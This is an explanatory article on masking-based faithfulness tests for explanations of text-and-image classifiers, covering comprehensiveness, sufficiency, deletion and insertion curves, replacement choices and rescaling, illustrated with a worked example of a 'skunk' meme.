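# Masking tests for the faithfulness of explanations in text-and-image classifiers

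## What the tests ask of an explanation

A text-and-image classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a piece of text and an image, taken together, to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have built such classifiers to detect hateful memes, for example, and to predict a diagnosis from a chest X-ray and the notes that go with it. The classifier returns a score for each class, usually a probability, without an explanation. An *explainer* is a method for explaining the prediction afterwards. It usually produces a *heatmap*, which gives each piece of the text and image a number; a high number means that the piece counted towards the prediction. Masking tests check whether a heatmap describes the classifier correctly. The tester hides the pieces with high numbers, or hides all the others, then runs the classifier again and measures how much the prediction changes.

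### The classifier and its heatmap

Text enters the classifier as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words ("dishwasher" may become three tokens). For images, many classifiers from around 2020 first run an object detector and take in the regions it finds, while current models generally cut the image into a grid of squares, called *patches*. The two kinds of input, or *modalities*, can differ greatly in size. In the data used in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022), a meme had 14 words on average, but the classifiers always received 100 image regions.

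Some predictions depend on both the text and the image. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the words "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The sentence and the picture are each harmless, but together they are mean. This example is not in the paper's dataset of 10,000 memes. For the hateful memes in the dataset, annotators looked for *benign confounders*, minimal replacements of the text or the image that make the meme harmless. In the skunk example, the picture could be replaced with one of roses, or the sentence with "skunks have a very particular smell". A classifier that relies on only the text or only the image cannot label all three versions correctly.

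How far a classifier can use such combinations depends on where it combines the text and the image. In *late fusion*, one model scores the text, another scores the image, and the classifier averages the two scores. The word "smell" then contributes the same amount whatever the picture shows. In *middle fusion*, the classifier joins the internal features of the two models and trains a small network on top. In *early fusion*, tokens and image pieces pass through the layers of one network together, so a picture of a skunk can change what "smell" contributes. Kiela and colleagues compared classifiers by the chance that each ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. A text-only model reached 69.0%, late fusion 69.3%, and the best early-fusion model of the time 75.4%. Recent classifiers often start from a language model that already accepts images. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026),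 for example, built the classifier in *Which Modality Decides?* on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

Early fusion has two main designs. VisualBERT, one of the models in the meme experiments, joins text tokens and image regions into a single sequence. Other models, such as LXMERT, keep two sequences and let each draw on the other. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a method for producing heatmaps for both designs. These networks pass information between tokens by *attention*, a table of weights that sets how much each token draws on every other. The method starts with a relevance table in which each token is relevant only to itself. At every layer, it multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, which measure how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each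 weight. It then drops the negative values, averages over the layer's parallel attention tables and uses the result to update the relevance table. The classifier bases its decision on one extra token, and that token's row in the relevance table gives a score for each text token and image region.

Chefer and colleagues shade the words in red and darken the image wherever relevance is low. Hee and colleagues also colour the words, but draw only the nine highest-ranked boxes on the picture because a hundred would clutter it. Other methods calculate relevance differently. *Text or Image?* (2024), for example, computes *Shapley values* for the tokens and patches of hateful memes. A Shapley value is a piece's effect on the score, averaged over many combinations of the other pieces. In each case, applying a threshold, or a budget such as "the top 10%", to the heatmap produces a *rationale*, the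 set of words and image regions that the explanation presents as the basis for the prediction. For the skunk meme, a rationale might consist of the word "smell" and the patches that cover the animal.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That rationale looks right because it picks out the same things a person would, which makes it *plausible*. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stress that an explanation can have either property without the other. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation carries legal consequences.

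Suppose a classifier has learned to call any meme with the word "smell" mean and ignores the picture. A faithful heatmap would mark "smell" and leave a skunk in the picture unmarked. A person would find this heatmap incomplete, but it would show a developer that the classifier ignores the picture. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a medical example. A classifier predicts pneumonia from an X-ray and a clinical note, and separate explainers highlight the cloudy areas of the lung and the word "cough". Clinicians associate both with pneumonia. But the classifier may have relied on "cough" alone, because the word often accompanies pneumonia labels in the training data, and the two highlights cannot show whether it did.

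Researchers measure plausibility against human annotations. They may compute the overlap between a rationale and the words or regions that people marked, or use the "pointing game", which counts how often the highest-scoring point of a heatmap falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains why these comparisons cannot establish faithfulness. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a heatmap that marks the road is correct about the classifier but scores poorly against a human-drawn box around the car. The comparison also fails when the classifier is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a bad prediction has to show the bad grounds for it.

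### Hiding the evidence

Masking tests intervene on the input rather than rely on human opinion. They are based on *erasure*, the idea that if the marked evidence mattered, hiding it should change the output. Free-text explanations need other tests, because a sentence such as "the skunk turns the compliment into an insult" marks no region that a tester could hide. According to *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), even when people map the sentence to a region by hand, they mask nearly the same pixels for different claims such as "snake body" and "scaly texture".

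DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, turned erasure into two measures that later work on images and text took over. Write *x* for the whole input, *r* for the rationale, and *f* for the score of the class that the model predicted on the whole input. The class stays fixed even if another one comes out on top after masking. Then:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

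sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* only)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester hides the rationale, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the rationale, and a small fall is good. The name "sufficiency" can be confusing because a rationale that suffices for the prediction has a *low* sufficiency score. Suppose the classifier gives the skunk meme a probability of 0.90 for "mean", and the rationale is "smell" and the skunk. If the probability drops to 0.30 when the rationale is hidden, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it drops only to 0.85 when everything else is hidden, sufficiency is 0.05, so the rationale does well on both tests.

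Comprehensiveness and sufficiency catch different faults. A rationale that marks the skunk but omits "smell" can still do well on comprehensiveness, because the meme is no longer mean without the skunk. It does badly on sufficiency, because a picture of a skunk with no text is not insulting and the classifier's score falls. If a text contains two insults and the rationale marks one, the marked insult may be enough to sustain the prediction, but hiding it leaves the other in place, so comprehensiveness stays low. Neither measure penalises size. A rationale that covers the whole input has a sufficiency of zero, and hiding it removes all the evidence. Testers therefore fix the rationale's size. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, or averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

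Their results on movie reviews show that plausibility and faithfulness scores can rank explainers differently. They compared attention weights with LIME, an explainer that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the input. Attention's ranking of the words was closer to people's, with an agreement score of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, where 1 is perfect. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. A random ranking scored 0.058, which indicates how much of the fall in the classifier's confidence comes from hiding words of any kind.

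Both measures can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the tester hid the rationale, which counts against it. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole input. DeYoung and colleagues found this for LIME on a reading-comprehension dataset, with an average sufficiency of −0.079. A negative value counts in the rationale's favor, because lower sufficiency is scored as better. It could mean that the rationale excludes distracting text, or that the model responds oddly to fragments of text.

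### Deletion and insertion curves

Any single budget is arbitrary, so Petsiuk and colleagues measure the score across all budgets. For the *deletion curve*, the tester hides features from the top of the ranking down until none remain, and plots the class probability against the fraction hidden. If the heatmap gives high ranks to the features that the model used, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. For the *insertion curve*, the tester starts from a fully masked input and restores features in the same order. With a good heatmap, the probability then rises early and the area is large. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the curves for pixels, but the features can also be tokens, patches or both.

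The curves and the two formulas measure closely related things. Let *x* without *k* stand for the input after the tester has hidden the top fraction *k*. The height of the deletion curve at that point is *f*(*x* without *k*), and its distance below the starting score *f*(*x*) is the comprehensiveness of a rationale of that size. Averaged over all values of *k* from 0 to 1:

average comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − area under the deletion curve

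Average sufficiency is likewise *f*(*x*) minus the area under the insertion curve, provided that the tester hides features in the same way throughout. The reversal of signs is a common source of confusion when reading results:

| Measure | What the tester does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | hides the rationale | high |
| Sufficiency | keeps only the rationale | low |
| Area under the deletion curve | hides features, top-ranked first | low |
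| Area under the insertion curve | restores features, top-ranked first | high |

Published variants combine or reverse these tests. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives a single score where higher is better. Chefer and colleagues also hide features starting from the lowest-ranked, so performance should stay high for as long as possible if the heatmap is good. They plot accuracy over 10,000 questions about images instead of the probability for one input.

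### Lost evidence or a strange input

All of these measures depend on a change in the score, which has two possible causes. If the tester paints a black square over the skunk and the probability of "mean" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the classifier may have lost evidence it was using. But the classifier trained on intact memes, so a meme with a black square in the middle is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike anything in the training data. The score may have changed for that reason alone, in which case the test counts in the heatmap's favor a drop that a square elsewhere would also have caused.

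Masking can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of an image restored onto a plain canvas, which a classifier may take for a balloon. To limit such effects, they started insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring a small patch hides too little when a good classifier can often fill it in from its surroundings. The choice of *replacement*, which is whatever is put in place of the hidden word or region, therefore affects the measurement.

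*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason, since deletion starts with the real image and insertion with a black one. But this advantage applies only to the early part of the deletion curve. Once the tester has hidden most of the image, the inputs are as strange as those at the start of insertion. Comparison with a random ranking removes some of the doubt, because random masking also produces strange inputs. Some doubt remains because a solid block of patches over the skunk and the same number of patches scattered across the picture may not be equally strange to the classifier.

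The benign confounders of Kiela and colleagues leave no hole in the picture. Replacing the skunk with roses gives an ordinary picture, so a fall in the score is hard to attribute to strangeness. The drawbacks are that the swap changes two things, removing the skunk and adding roses, and that somebody has to find a suitable picture. Hasić and colleagues use generative models to produce realistic edits of this kind automatically. They also point out that masking measures the response to *absent* evidence, and that any estimate of a modality's contribution depends on what the input is compared with. The skunk's contribution measured against a black square is a different quantity from its contribution measured against roses, and for the same classifier one can be large and the other small.

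## Running the test on a text-and-image pair, step by step

To test one heatmap, the tester runs the classifier many times on altered copies of the same text-and-image pair. The full procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on the whole input, and record the predicted class and its score.
2. Compute the heatmap for that class.
3. Rank the words, and separately the patches, from the highest heatmap score to the lowest.
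4. Choose the budgets, for instance the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of each ranking. Each budget gives one rationale.
5. For each budget, hide the rationale's words, then its patches, then both. Run the classifier each time and record the score of the class from step 1.
6. For each budget, keep the rationale and hide the rest, again in the text, in the image and in both.
7. Subtract each of these scores from the score in step 1. Averaged over the budgets, the differences from step 5 give comprehensiveness and those from step 6 give sufficiency.
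8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 with random rationales of the same size, and compare.

With four budgets, steps 5 and 6 take 24 runs, and ten random rationales for each budget add 240. Published tests usually omit some of these runs. Many mask only one modality at a time, and several don't include random rationales for comparison.

Step 6 has two versions when the tester keeps part of only one modality. The usual insertion test, as Ky and colleagues define it, restores patches to a masked image while the text stays whole. Their own measure also masks the text. For the skunk meme, the first version tests whether the skunk patches are enough when combined with the whole sentence, and the second tests whether they are enough alone, which they should not be.

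### Classes, tokens and budgets

The tester tracks the score for the predicted class, even if the prediction is wrong. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021), which deals with text classifiers, also treats the predicted labels as the correct answers. Tracking the correct class instead can reverse the result. Suppose a classifier labels a harmless meme "mean" because it contains the word "smell". Hiding "smell" lowers the score for "mean" and raises the score for "harmless". A tester who tracked "harmless" would therefore give a low rating to a heatmap that correctly highlighted the cause of the error.

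Mistakes can therefore go through the same test as correct predictions. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) split their results by whether the model answered correctly. Their explainer, VTRACE, is designed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It scored better than the strongest alternative in both groups.

In step 3, the tester must decide which tokens to rank. A model built on a language model receives instructions and formatting as well as the user's words. Ky and colleagues mask only the words of the question. For multiple-choice questions, their prompts also included an instruction to answer with just the letter. If the tester hid that instruction, the model might start its answer with another word, and the probability of "B" would fall even though the model had lost no evidence.

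Percentage budgets work poorly for short texts. The skunk meme has six words, so 5% of its text is less than a third of a word. Hee and colleagues' memes have 100 image regions each, so a 5% budget covers five regions but not one full word. The tester has to round up or set the text budget as a number of words. *MM-SHAP* (2022), which masks both modalities to compute Shapley values, instead cuts the image into fewer, larger patches when the text is short, and uses only 16 in most of its experiments. This brings the number of patches closer to the number of words, but a patch that covers a sixteenth of the picture cannot separate a skunk from the grass around it.

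The tester also has to decide where in the model to hide part of the image. *MM-SHAP* blacks out pixels before the classifier processes the picture, so the same code works for models that cut the image into patches and for models that first run an object detector. However, the black squares may change which regions the detector finds. Chefer and colleagues remove regions after the detector has run, which leaves the other regions unchanged. But the detector's boxes can overlap, so part of a removed object may remain visible in another box.

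The spacing of the budgets affects the average. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) masks 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the tokens, the same steps as Chefer and colleagues. Six of these nine budgets lie in the first quarter of the ranking, so a plain average mostly reflects the top-ranked features, while the area under the curve gives equal weight to every part of the ranking. Papers on text classifiers, such as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), often report the plain average as AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve". AOPC values are comparable only if they come from the same budgets.

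### The skunk meme in numbers

This table uses invented scores to show the test on the skunk meme at a single budget. The rationale is the word "smell" and the patches that show the skunk.

| What the classifier receives | Score for "mean" |
|---|---|
| The whole meme | 0.90 |
| The meme without "smell" | 0.35 |
| The meme without the skunk patches | 0.30 |
| The meme without either | 0.20 |
| Only "smell" and the skunk patches | 0.80 |
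| The meme without a random rationale of equal size | 0.78 |
| Nothing (all words and patches masked) | 0.15 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 for the word, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for the patches, and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for the two together. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the rationale does well on both measures.

The separate falls add up to 1.15, which is more than the classifier's starting score of 0.90. This happens because the word and the skunk are insulting only together, so hiding either one removes most of the evidence. A tester who masked one modality at a time therefore could not add the two results to find the effect of masking the whole rationale.

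Hiding the random rationale lowers the score by 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12, so the margin over random is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. This margin is the part of the fall due to the heatmap's choice of words and patches. The random rationale should be equal in size within each modality, so here it consists of one word and as many patches as cover the skunk. A draw from one common pool would consist mostly of image pieces, which made up seven out of eight pieces in Hee and colleagues' memes. The tester should also average over several random rationales, because with six words to choose from, one in six hides "smell" itself.

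### What the random comparison changes

*ICE* (2026) shows how much this step can matter, although only for text. It applies two tests to the step-by-step reasoning of ten commercial language models. The first uses the comprehensiveness score of DeYoung and colleagues, with 0.5 as the pass mark. The second compares the explanation with random tokens and requires it to beat them at least 55% of the time. The two tests disagreed about comprehensiveness in 44% of cases. In 92% of the disagreements, the explanation passed the first test and failed the second. These explanations typically had comprehensiveness scores between 0.65 and 0.99, but random tokens scored about as high.

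The skunk rationale, at 0.70, would pass the first test. It would still pass if hiding random pieces had lowered the score by 0.65 instead of 0.12, although the heatmap would then be hardly better than chance. The two pass marks are arbitrary, and different ones would change the 44% figure. They do not affect the finding that random tokens often scored as high as the explanation.

A random ranking can also reveal faults in the test itself. On Ky and colleagues' combined score, insertion area minus deletion area, a random ranking should average about zero, because hiding a random 30% of the words leaves the same kind of input as restoring a random 70%. In their test on yes/no questions about objects in pictures, a random ranking of the words scored 0.024 and 0.039 for two of the models, but −0.633 for the third, LLaVA-1.5. Chance cannot explain an average so far from zero over a whole dataset.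 Either the two curves must have differed in something besides the order in which words were hidden or restored, or the ranking was not random. Until the cause is known, the other explainers' scores on that model are hard to interpret.

### Which output to measure

The worked example uses the probability of one class, which is the usual choice when the tester has access to it, because probability responds to small changes. If masking lowers the probability of "mean" from 0.90 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.35, even though the classifier still labels the meme "mean".

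Accuracy would not register that change. It is the share of inputs for which the top answer is correct, so it needs many inputs and changes only when a top answer does. It also starts below 100%: LXMERT, for example, answers about 72% of the questions correctly on the dataset that Huang and colleagues use. The questions it gets wrong stay in the average, and masking may correct some of those answers. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* avoids this problem by measuring agreement with the model's original predictions, which is 100% before masking by definition.

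Many current models write an answer instead of choosing from a list of classes. The tester can keep the original answer fixed and ask how probable it remains after masking. For an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, Ky and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

*f* = P(*y*₁) × P(*y*₂ given *y*₁) × … × P(*yₙ* given all earlier tokens)

This joint probability works well for "Yes" or "B" but becomes tiny for long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens scores 0.73 and one of a hundred tokens scores about 0.00003. Yuan and colleagues, who score whole passages of reasoning, therefore take the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases. *DEX-AR* (2026) uses perplexity, which is one divided by that root, and computes it for a reference answer instead of the model's own. Perplexity rises as the model becomes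 less confident, so when the tester hides the top-ranked pixels first, a larger area under the curve indicates a better explanation, the opposite of an ordinary deletion curve.

When an answer is longer than one token, keeping it fixed can make the score understate how much the model relied on the image when it first wrote the answer. The model receives the earlier part of the answer as input when it scores each token, and that text can reveal a good deal about the picture. After "the animal in the picture is a", for example, later tokens can stay probable even if every patch is masked.

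CLIP scores how well a text fits an image and doesn't output classes or answers. In *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Imran and Lee (2025) test explanations of CLIP and report "confidence drop" and "confidence increase" separately for images and captions. Confidence drop is how far confidence falls when only the important parts remain, so it corresponds to sufficiency and lower is better, though the name suggests comprehensiveness. For images, their explainer had the smallest drop (0.92) and the largest increase. For captions, it again had the smallest drop (0.94), but four older methods had larger increases, the best reaching 46.87 against its 36.72, a weakness that the image results alone would not have shown.

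### Rescaling between the full and the empty input

In the meme example, the classifier still gives "mean" a score of 0.15 when the input is empty. This floor varies between models and between the classes of a single model. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, show how ignoring the floor can mislead a tester. One of their classifiers detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" for an empty text. Human annotators marked nothing in the comment "makes sense. have a good one" because it contained no attack. This empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0 for comprehensiveness. It appeared sufficient because the classifier predicts "no attack" without any evidence. A hateful-meme classifier that labels a blank meme harmless would produce the same result for every harmless meme.

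Their remedy is to divide by the *null difference*, the gap between the scores for the full and the empty input. With *f*(∅) for the score when everything is masked, and leaving aside their limits at 0 and 1, the formulas reduce to:

rescaled comprehensiveness = (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)) / (*f*(*x*) − *f*(∅))

rescaled sufficiency = (*f*(*r* only) − *f*(∅)) / (*f*(*x*) − *f*(∅))

The rescaled joint fall is the share of the available score lost when the rationale is masked, and rescaled sufficiency is the share that the rationale restores alone. Higher values are better for both, whereas lower values are better for the sufficiency measure in step 7. For the meme, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the rescaled joint fall is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93 and rescaled sufficiency is 0.65 / 0.75 = 0.87. The rationale accounts for nearly all of the score that the classifier got from the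 meme.

After rescaling, the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty text. Rescaling also removed a difference in a fact-checking dataset, where hiding the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. A similar difference between negative and positive film reviews remained, so the floor does not explain every gap between classes. Carton and colleagues also found that, in five of six datasets, the same human rationales had lower unscaled sufficiency for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare explanations of different models.

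Rescaling fails when the null difference is small. If a classifier gives "harmless" a score of 0.90 for the full meme and 0.88 for a blank one, the null difference is 0.02, so a change of 0.01 covers half the scale. Carton and colleagues clip values to between 0 and 1, which keeps averages stable but hides cases where masking raised the model's confidence. It would be safer to leave out inputs with a very small null difference and report how many there were.

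For text alone, the floor is usually a sequence with every token deleted or, as in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), set to zero. A text-and-image pair has more than one possible floor. If the tester masks only patches, the score can't fall below the classifier's score for the intact text with a fully masked image. Dividing by the gap to a completely empty input would make every image heatmap look weak.

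*GLIMPSE* (2025) measures insertion relative to a blank image. With the top 5% of patches restored, most of the explainers it tested scored near or below zero, so the patches they ranked highest left the model no more confident than a blank image did. The cause could be the explainers or the strange look of a few patches on an empty background. Regions based on human attention scored above zero at the same 5%, so sparse patches do not always have this effect. But people may mark more compact regions than explainers do, and these would look less strange.

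### The experiment that later papers copied

In 2021, Chefer and colleagues introduced the method that later tests of heatmaps on text and images followed. They used LXMERT and VisualBERT on VQA, a dataset of questions about pictures. Models of this kind treat question answering as classification, with each possible answer as a class. Huang and colleagues' version has 3,129 classes.

For 10,000 random questions from the validation set, Chefer and colleagues computed heatmaps with their own method and several others. They then removed tokens from one modality at a time and left the other whole. In one run they started with the highest-ranked tokens, in a second with the lowest-ranked, and for each they measured the area under the accuracy curve. The results for LXMERT, in percent, were:

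| Explainer | Image, highest first (low is good) | Image, lowest first (high is good) | Text, highest first (low is good) | Text, lowest first (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| Transformer attribution | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| Partial LRP | 52.82 | 60.90 | 24.22 | 45.15 |
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
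| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |

Raw attention uses the attention weights of the last layer, and rollout combines those of all layers. Grad-CAM weights the last layer's attention by its gradients. Partial LRP and Transformer attribution trace the class score backwards through the network. Transformer attribution is an earlier method by the same team.

The experiment has no random ranking, but comparing the two directions partly compensates for this. A random ranking would give the same area on average from either end, so the gap between the two columns shows how far an explainer is from chance. For images, the gap is 12 points for the new method and less than 1 for Grad-CAM, whose ranking of the image regions was close to chance. On text, rollout is worse than chance, because removing the words it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest.

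The image areas all lie between 51 and 64, while the text areas range from 21 to 49. Chefer and colleagues note that accuracy never reaches 0% in these tests, even with every token of one modality removed, because the model can often give a reasonable answer from the other modality alone. LXMERT can guess the answer to many questions without the picture, which limits how far any image heatmap can lower the curve. Small differences between image scores are therefore hard to interpret. The researchers found another reason when they switched off parts of their own method and the image scores hardly changed. LXMERT receives only 36 image regions, the variants of the method usually ranked the same one as most important, and that region was often enough for the answer.

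Huang and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 on models they had built on top of CLIP, using 10,000 questions held out from training. They masked image patches and fragments of words, again in separate runs. They report an advantage over rollout on images and over Chefer and colleagues' method on text. They also extended the test to captions, where accuracy is not available, by scoring how well a caption matches the picture and reference captions. They compared several ways of combining the heatmaps of single words into one for the whole caption and found no significant difference.

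In May 2026, Cui, Fan and Chen ran the test again on LXMERT in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, using 10,000 VQA questions and masking one modality at a time. They present the results "for reference only" because they had come to distrust numerical scores after a separate object-detection experiment, in which adding a noisy step to their own method raised its average precision from 11.6 to 13.2. But that experiment measures plausibility, since it compares heatmaps with the outlines of objects. It gives little reason to distrust a masking test, which uses no outlines.

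Cui and colleagues also argue that they cannot evaluate their text explanations directly, since these mix meaning with grammar. They infer that their text explanations must be better than those of earlier methods because their image explanations are, and because their method processes both modalities in the same way. The difficulty they describe again concerns plausibility. A person may not see why a heatmap marks "is" or "the", but a masking test only has to hide the word and measure what happens, and they did run that test on the text. The inference from images to text is also weak. In the table above, Chefer and colleagues' method is clearly better than Transformer attribution on images but almost level with it on text. The masking test does not fully support the premise either. Cui and colleagues concede this, and their advantage on images rests largely on how the heatmaps look.

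More recent designs keep the deletion and insertion curves but also mask both modalities together. Ky and colleagues run image-only, text-only and joint tests at 11 budgets from 0 to 100%. Yuan and colleagues divide the ranked tokens into up to 20 equal groups and run image-only and joint tests, using a single ranking of words and patches for the joint test. With the same model in both tests, their explainer VTRACE had a deletion area, averaged over six sets of visual reasoning problems, of about 0.34 when they removed only image tokens and about 0.18 when they removed both kinds. Much of the 0.34 therefore reflects what the model could still do with the text rather than how well VTRACE had ranked the patches.

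## Masking words, and what text-only tests can take for granted

Text is easier to mask than an image. A sentence with one word removed is still text, and some language models have a token that stands for a missing word. But the choice of replacement affects text-only tests too, sometimes enough to change which explainer scores best. Several remedies require training the model on masked text first.

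### Ways to hide a word

The simplest way to mask a word is to delete it, as DeYoung and colleagues do. Without "smell", the skunk meme reads "love the way you today". This is ungrammatical, and because language models record each token's position, the classifier now receives "today" as the fifth word instead of the sixth.

Replacing a word with a *mask token* keeps the other words in place. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers often turn into classifiers, learned by guessing words that this token had replaced in their training texts. The *padding token* and the *unknown token* also preserve the length, but neither normally stands for a hidden word. The padding token fills up short inputs, and the unknown token stands for anything outside the model's vocabulary. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters instead.

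The tester can also leave the text unchanged and *block attention* to a token, so that no other token can draw on it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this because deleting the token would shift the remaining ones and require tokenizing the text again.

Finally, a language model can replace the word, for example "smell" with "look", which keeps the sentence grammatical but adds new content. Over a picture of a skunk, "love the way you look today" is still an insult, so the score for "mean" might hardly fall even if the classifier had relied on "smell". A language model that receives only the text cannot avoid such substitutes.

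| Replacement for "smell" | What the classifier receives | Length and positions | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "love the way you today" | shorter, later words move up | broken |
| Mask token | the sentence with a marked gap | unchanged | a gap that BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill |
| Padding or unknown token | the sentence with a filler | unchanged | a gap with no such training |
| Blocked attention | the whole sentence, with "smell" cut off from the other words | unchanged | broken for the other words |
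| Substitute | "love the way you look today" | unchanged if the new word has as many tokens | intact |

*ICE* shows how much depends on this choice. One of its experiments tested explanations of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on sentences from film reviews, and measured how often a rationale preserved more of the prediction than random words did. Attention-based rationales did so in 59.8% of comparisons when words were deleted, 12.9% when they were replaced with unknown tokens, and 13.4% when they were replaced with padding tokens. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word and had no training with masks, and *ICE* attributes the low rates to degenerate outputs. Comparing rationales with random words did not correct for this, even though the test hid words in the same way for both. Noise alone would have given a rate near 50%, so the fillers must have put the rationales at a systematic disadvantage.

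*ICE* also compared deleting words with replacing them with words drawn at random from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that point to a class. In one test, Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, classified whether one sentence follows from another. When words were deleted, attention won 86.4% of its comparisons, more than a gradient-based explainer. When words were replaced, attention won only 42.6%, while the gradient-based explainer won 83.4%. Switching from deletion to replacement moved attention across the 55% pass mark in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

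Neither deleting words nor replacing them with borrowed ones is consistently more lenient. On long film reviews, most models had higher win rates with borrowed words, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves only a fragment. *ICE* recommends reporting results for at least two replacements and treating any gap between those results as uncertainty. Agreement between them is reassuring, but both replacements can have the same fault.

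### What unfamiliar text does to the score

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain more precisely why unfamiliar inputs matter. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the score to change, and that the problem is what the new score reflects. This differs from the usual complaint, which is that the effect of losing evidence is hard to separate from the effect of a strange input.

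Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask token and compares the two scores. But the training data for this task never contained a lone mask token, so the model's score for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the developer's settings. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and one of the two scores here has little to do with that. Hase and colleagues leave open how much these influences affect scores in practice.

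They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, then hid a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens using different methods and measured the drop in accuracy. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. Setting a token's internal representation to zero lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than using a mask token, and deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Averaging predictions over ten sets of substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

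Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how familiar the masked text is to the model. This works for replacements that only remove content, but less well for substitutes, which can add evidence for the wrong class while keeping the sentence ordinary. The low accuracy with substitutes therefore doesn't show that the sentences were unfamiliar to the model.

Models without a learned mask token give a different picture. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model that predicts the next token. They had *fine-tuned* one version, meaning that they trained it further on the task. The other was a general version trained to follow instructions. They counted a masked text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The table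 gives the share of such texts on film-review sentences, with the range across three explainers and, in the first row, three editor models:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes from an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

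Hase and colleagues found mask tokens among the best replacements for BERT and RoBERTa, but they were among the worst for the instruction-following model. The advice to use a mask token therefore applies to models that learned one. Many current text-and-image classifiers start from models like Gemma, which did not learn one.

The low figures for the fine-tuned model may mean that it copes well with damaged text, or that fine-tuning has eroded its general knowledge of language, so that it no longer detects the damage. A second result favors the first explanation, at least for ranking explainers. All the replacements gave much the same ranking on the fine-tuned model, whereas only the three editor models gave similar rankings on the instruction-following model.

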